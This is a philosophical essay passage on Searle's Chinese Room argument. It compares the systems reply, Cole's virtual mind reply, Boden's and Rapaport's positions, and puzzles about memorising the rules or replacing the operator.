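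Size alone proves little, since a huge library with no readers understands nothing. Dennett's main argument was about levels. Searle had written to him that all the paper in the world would add nothing to the powers of the man's brain. Dennett replied that nobody had said it would, and that the claim was that the whole system has powers the man lacks.

Dennett also said that he understands English but his brain doesn't. Searle found this as implausible as saying that he digests pizza but his stomach doesn't. Dennett answered that the choice of verb matters. A stomach digests pizza but doesn't eat or enjoy it, and it would be pointless to search a man for the part that enjoys pizza. He thought Searle was making the same mistake in reverse, by finding no part of the room that understands Chinese and concluding that the room doesn't either.

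Even if Searle insists that understanding is like digesting, which a person does because her stomach does, some whole must understand Chinese although none of its parts does. If a Chinese woman understands Chinese because her brain does, we can ask which part of her brain does, and eventually we will reach cells that understand nothing. Searle's own view of the mind requires such a whole. In the same exchange, he compares mental states to the liquidity of water, a real feature of the water at a higher level than its molecules.

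Searle replied that he had never denied that a whole can have properties its parts lack. He called the distinction between levels valid but irrelevant, because neither the man nor the system has any way to attach meaning to the Chinese symbols. To show this, he quoted the memorisation objection from his review, which does infer that the system has no way to do so because the man has none. Copeland had good reasons to reject that inference. Without it, Searle is left with a challenge to explain how a system could attach meaning to symbols, which he complained nobody had even begun to do.

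In *The Mind as the Software of the Brain*, Block describes one attempt to explain how the system's symbols get their meaning. Functionalists hold that a symbol gets its meaning from what it does in someone's thinking. When Block learned Newtonian mechanics, he met words such as "mass", "force" and "energy" more or less all at once, without definitions in terms he already knew. He learned what they meant by using them to solve homework problems and explain how a pendulum behaves. On this view, a system gives its symbols meaning by using them, so it doesn't need a separate way of attaching meanings. The Chinese symbols would have a use in the system's reasoning about restaurants, but no such use in the operator's own thinking.

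Block also discusses a difficulty for this view. If "1" stood for 2, "2" for 4 and "3" for 6, and we reinterpreted the arithmetical operations to match, all the familiar statements of arithmetic would still be true. So the way people calculate with numerals isn't enough to fix which numbers they stand for. Functionalists answer that people also say "two cats" when they see a pair of cats, so perception and action help to fix the meaning. A room that only exchanges slips of paper has very little of either. This is as much a problem for the virtual mind reply as for the systems reply, since calling the Chinese speaker a virtual person doesn't give her any more contact with the things her words stand for.

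Dennett preferred to argue from what a system can do. He pointed out that a computer running an oil refinery actually controls it rather than simulating control. If a program could control a human body as well as a brain does, he thought the body would have a mind in the only intelligible sense. Searle answered that a steam locomotive and an electric one can pull the same train at the same speed on different principles. But both locomotives do pull the train. His comparison shows that the same performance can have different causes, but whether this matters depends on whether understanding is a matter of what a system does or how it does it.

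### Boden on persons and brains

In *Escaping from the Chinese Room* (1988), the British cognitive scientist Margaret Boden gave the argument about levels a more definite subject when discussing Searle's claim that a robot with the operator inside it would have no mental states.

Boden objects that the operator is doing the job of the robot's brain. The Stanford Encyclopedia quotes her as saying that computational psychologists don't credit a brain with "seeing bean-sprouts or understanding English", because people do these things and their brains make it possible. Looking for understanding in the operator therefore mistakes the cause of the robot's intelligence for the thing that is intelligent.

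Another example involving a robot illustrates the same point about pain. Lawrence Davis described it at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1974, and Dennett later retold it. The robot contains an army of office workers, connected by telephone, who together carry out whatever processes a functionalist theory identifies with pain. If the theory is true, the robot is in pain, but nobody would expect the workers to feel pain.

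In both stories the robot is an obvious candidate for the one who understands or suffers. The original room has no such candidate, since the man and his papers together resemble a person no more than a brain does. Boden's principle could therefore count against crediting the room, as well as the operator, with understanding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, she holds that a person is an agent identical with neither a brain nor a body. This is closer to Cole's virtual person than to a system of man, rules and paper.

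Boden also argues about the original room, in what Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *Boden's Reply* calls the "English reply". The operator has to understand English to follow the rules, so the room contains some understanding even if nobody in it understands Chinese. She thinks something similar is true of computers. A program makes things happen depending on the information it receives, so she denies that programs are purely formal. This may give a computer a minimal grasp of an instruction such as "go to the next row", but that is far less than understanding hamburgers. The minimal grasp would also belong to whatever follows the instructions, whereas her argument about the robot attributes understanding to the robot as a whole.

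Boden's last point bears on Searle's remark that paper adds nothing to the powers of the brain. Searle compared intentionality with photosynthesis, which depends on particular chemicals. Boden replies that biochemists can explain how chlorophyll helps make carbohydrates, but nobody can explain how the chemistry of neurons makes a thought be *about* something. Researchers who study the question mostly look at how neurons carry information. If carrying information is what matters, the paper in the room may contribute something, since it carries most of the information there.

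### Why Cole rejects the whole system

Cole agrees with the systems reply that the operator doesn't understand Chinese, but he thinks the whole system doesn't either. The memorisation objection suggests one reason. Once the operator has memorised the ledger, nothing in the system is outside him. If a defender of the systems reply still says that the whole system understands Chinese, she seems to be saying that the operator does, which she had denied.

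A defender of the systems reply can say that containing a system is different from being that system. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Cole argued in 1984, as Block did later, that the operator would not become the system by memorising it. The man's head would contain two distinct persons, and the one who understood Chinese would be a part of him. This answers Searle, but only by giving up the claim that the *whole* understands. Positing a second person in the operator's head is already most of what the virtual mind reply proposes.

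Cole's other reason is that one system could support minds with incompatible traits, as in his room that answers in Chinese and Korean. A defender of the systems reply can say without contradiction that the room produces both sets of answers, but this doesn't tell us whose opinions they express. Similarly, a publisher can bring out one book that praises Mao and another that condemns him, but we would attribute these opinions to the two authors rather than say that the publisher both admires Mao and doesn't.

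### A system can be a process

The best answer to Cole is that a system need not be a collection of parts. A traffic jam can last all morning even though every car in it at eight o'clock has left by nine. Two jams can form on the same road, one in each direction. We identify a jam over time by how its cars hold one another up, rather than by which cars are in it.

If the system in the Chinese Room is the organised process of handling Chinese symbols, it doesn't become the operator when he memorises the rules. It happens in him, as a traffic jam happens on a road. A room that answers in two languages contains two such systems, and neither has to share the other's opinions. On this view, Cole's objections no longer apply.

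An example that Block borrows from the philosopher Hilary Putnam helps answer the objection that only the man and the paper are really there, and that a process is just a way of describing what they do. A rigid round peg one inch across won't go through a square hole with a diagonal of one inch, because each side of the hole is only about 0.7 inches long. The explanation is the same whether the board is wood or glass. Describing every molecule could add detail, but the shapes would still be real and would still explain why the peg doesn't fit. If a program's organisation explains the Chinese answers in this way, it isn't just a convenient fiction, though this leaves open whether it understands anything.

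Rapaport came close to the same position. He thinks that processes understand and programs don't. In the handout for his comments on Cole, he adds that a computer considered as an inert mechanism doesn't understand either, but that the computer *running* the program does. A defender of the systems reply could adopt this almost word for word, but would reject his further claim that the operator understands too.

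Block's terminology also suggests that the disagreement is partly verbal. He presents his two systems as a version of the systems reply. But his Chinese system is distinct from the operator and exists because the operator is following the rules, so it meets the definition of a second subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists him among the first to press the systems reply and also among those who have apparently endorsed the virtual mind reply.

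We can test whether the replies differ in more than wording by looking for a case in which the process ends but the virtual person continues. Suppose the programmers replace the rule book overnight with a shorter one that produces the same answers by different steps. They convert all the notes, so the Chinese speaker still remembers her visitors, holds the same opinions and finishes the story she began the day before. Rapaport's strict definition of a process includes a particular program, so by that definition the old process has ended. Cole could say that the same virtual person continues, because he takes persons to be more abstract than the systems that realise them. A defender of the systems reply would have to say either that the Chinese speaker ceased to exist overnight or that a system can survive a change of program.

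A defender of the systems reply would probably say that the system can survive a change of program, since the new program preserves everything that made us think there was one speaker. But then she is identifying the system by its memories, beliefs and aims, as Cole identifies a person, and the two views differ mainly in terminology. They differ substantially only if "system" means the operator and his equipment.

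### Memorisation, a new operator and two languages

All four views in the table imply that memorising the rules makes no difference to whether anyone understands Chinese. Searle agrees, because he thinks nobody understands it in either case. If the operator has memorised half the ledger and still looks up the other half, the Chinese speaker's answers stay the same, and no defender of a second subject would say that she is now partly inside his head. Only someone who identifies her with the collection of parts has to revise which parts make her up each time he learns another page.

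Replacing the operator doesn't clearly distinguish the views either. A football club survives the sale of its goalkeeper, so even a system defined by its parts might survive the loss of one man. On Rapaport's view, the first operator stops understanding Chinese when he puts down the pencil, and the second starts when he picks it up. The woman they both implement might not notice the change.

The replies give different accounts of what happens to the Chinese speaker if the operator memorises everything, teaches it all to a successor and then retires. No physical part of the original system is still in use. If the system was a collection of parts, the original speaker no longer exists, and a new one in the successor's head seems to remember conversations she never had. If the system was a process, or if Cole is right, the same speaker continues with a new operator. Block could say that the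 speaker has moved to another body.

Block imagines that the operator quits his job to become a magician, and says the Chinese system would then disappear. If the Chinese system decided to become a magician, it could only make plans, which would have to wait whenever the operator went home. If a successor took over the operator's job, the system could carry on with those plans, because it needs somebody to do the work but not that particular man.

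If one room answers in two languages, the systems reply implies that it contains one understander with inconsistent opinions if the understander is the collection of parts, but two if understanders are processes. In the version where the operator memorises the rules, Block would have to count three systems, including the operator, while Cole would count two virtual persons besides him. Rapaport would say that the operator understands both languages without knowing that he understands either.

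The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests a variation in which one running system controls two robots, one speaking only Chinese and the other only English. Suppose a visitor damages the Chinese robot's arm, and it complains while the English robot chats cheerfully. Boden's principle implies that if anyone is complaining, it is the Chinese robot. Cole would say it is the virtual person who speaks through that robot. Neither Boden nor Cole would attribute the complaint to the English robot, although the same machine produces the words of both. It would be strange to insist that a single subject was both complaining and chatting cheerfully.

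### What each view concedes to Searle

Rapaport concedes the least, granting only that the operator can reasonably *say* he doesn't understand Chinese. He therefore has to explain away the operator's apparent lack of understanding, which most critics accept as real, but he can still hold that the computer, the operator and any virtual person all understand.

Defenders of the systems reply accept that the operator doesn't understand Chinese. They can keep strong AI almost exactly as Searle defined it, because they can say that the whole system, a computer with its memory and program, literally understands.

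Cole concedes that no computer will itself ever understand a natural language, so he gives up strong AI as Searle defined it. But he doesn't accept Searle's further conclusion that running a program could never be enough for understanding.

Cole's concession is smaller than it sounds for another reason. A defender of the systems reply who identifies the system with a process also has to deny that the computer, as a box of circuits, understands anything, since the same box can sit idle or run two programs that express opposite opinions. When she says that "the computer" understands Chinese, she must mean something the computer does, while Cole prefers to say that somebody the computer produces understands it.

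Block makes a concession that could weaken both the systems reply and the replies that posit a second subject. He doubts whether there is anything it is like to be the Chinese system, because consciousness may depend on how symbol processing is implemented as well as on the processing itself. He still thinks the system could be intelligent and have thoughts. But Searle later argued that intentionality requires consciousness. If that is right, and Block's doubt is justified, the system has no thoughts about restaurants or anything else. Calling it a virtual person wouldn't help, because a virtual person would also have to be conscious for its words to be about restaurants.
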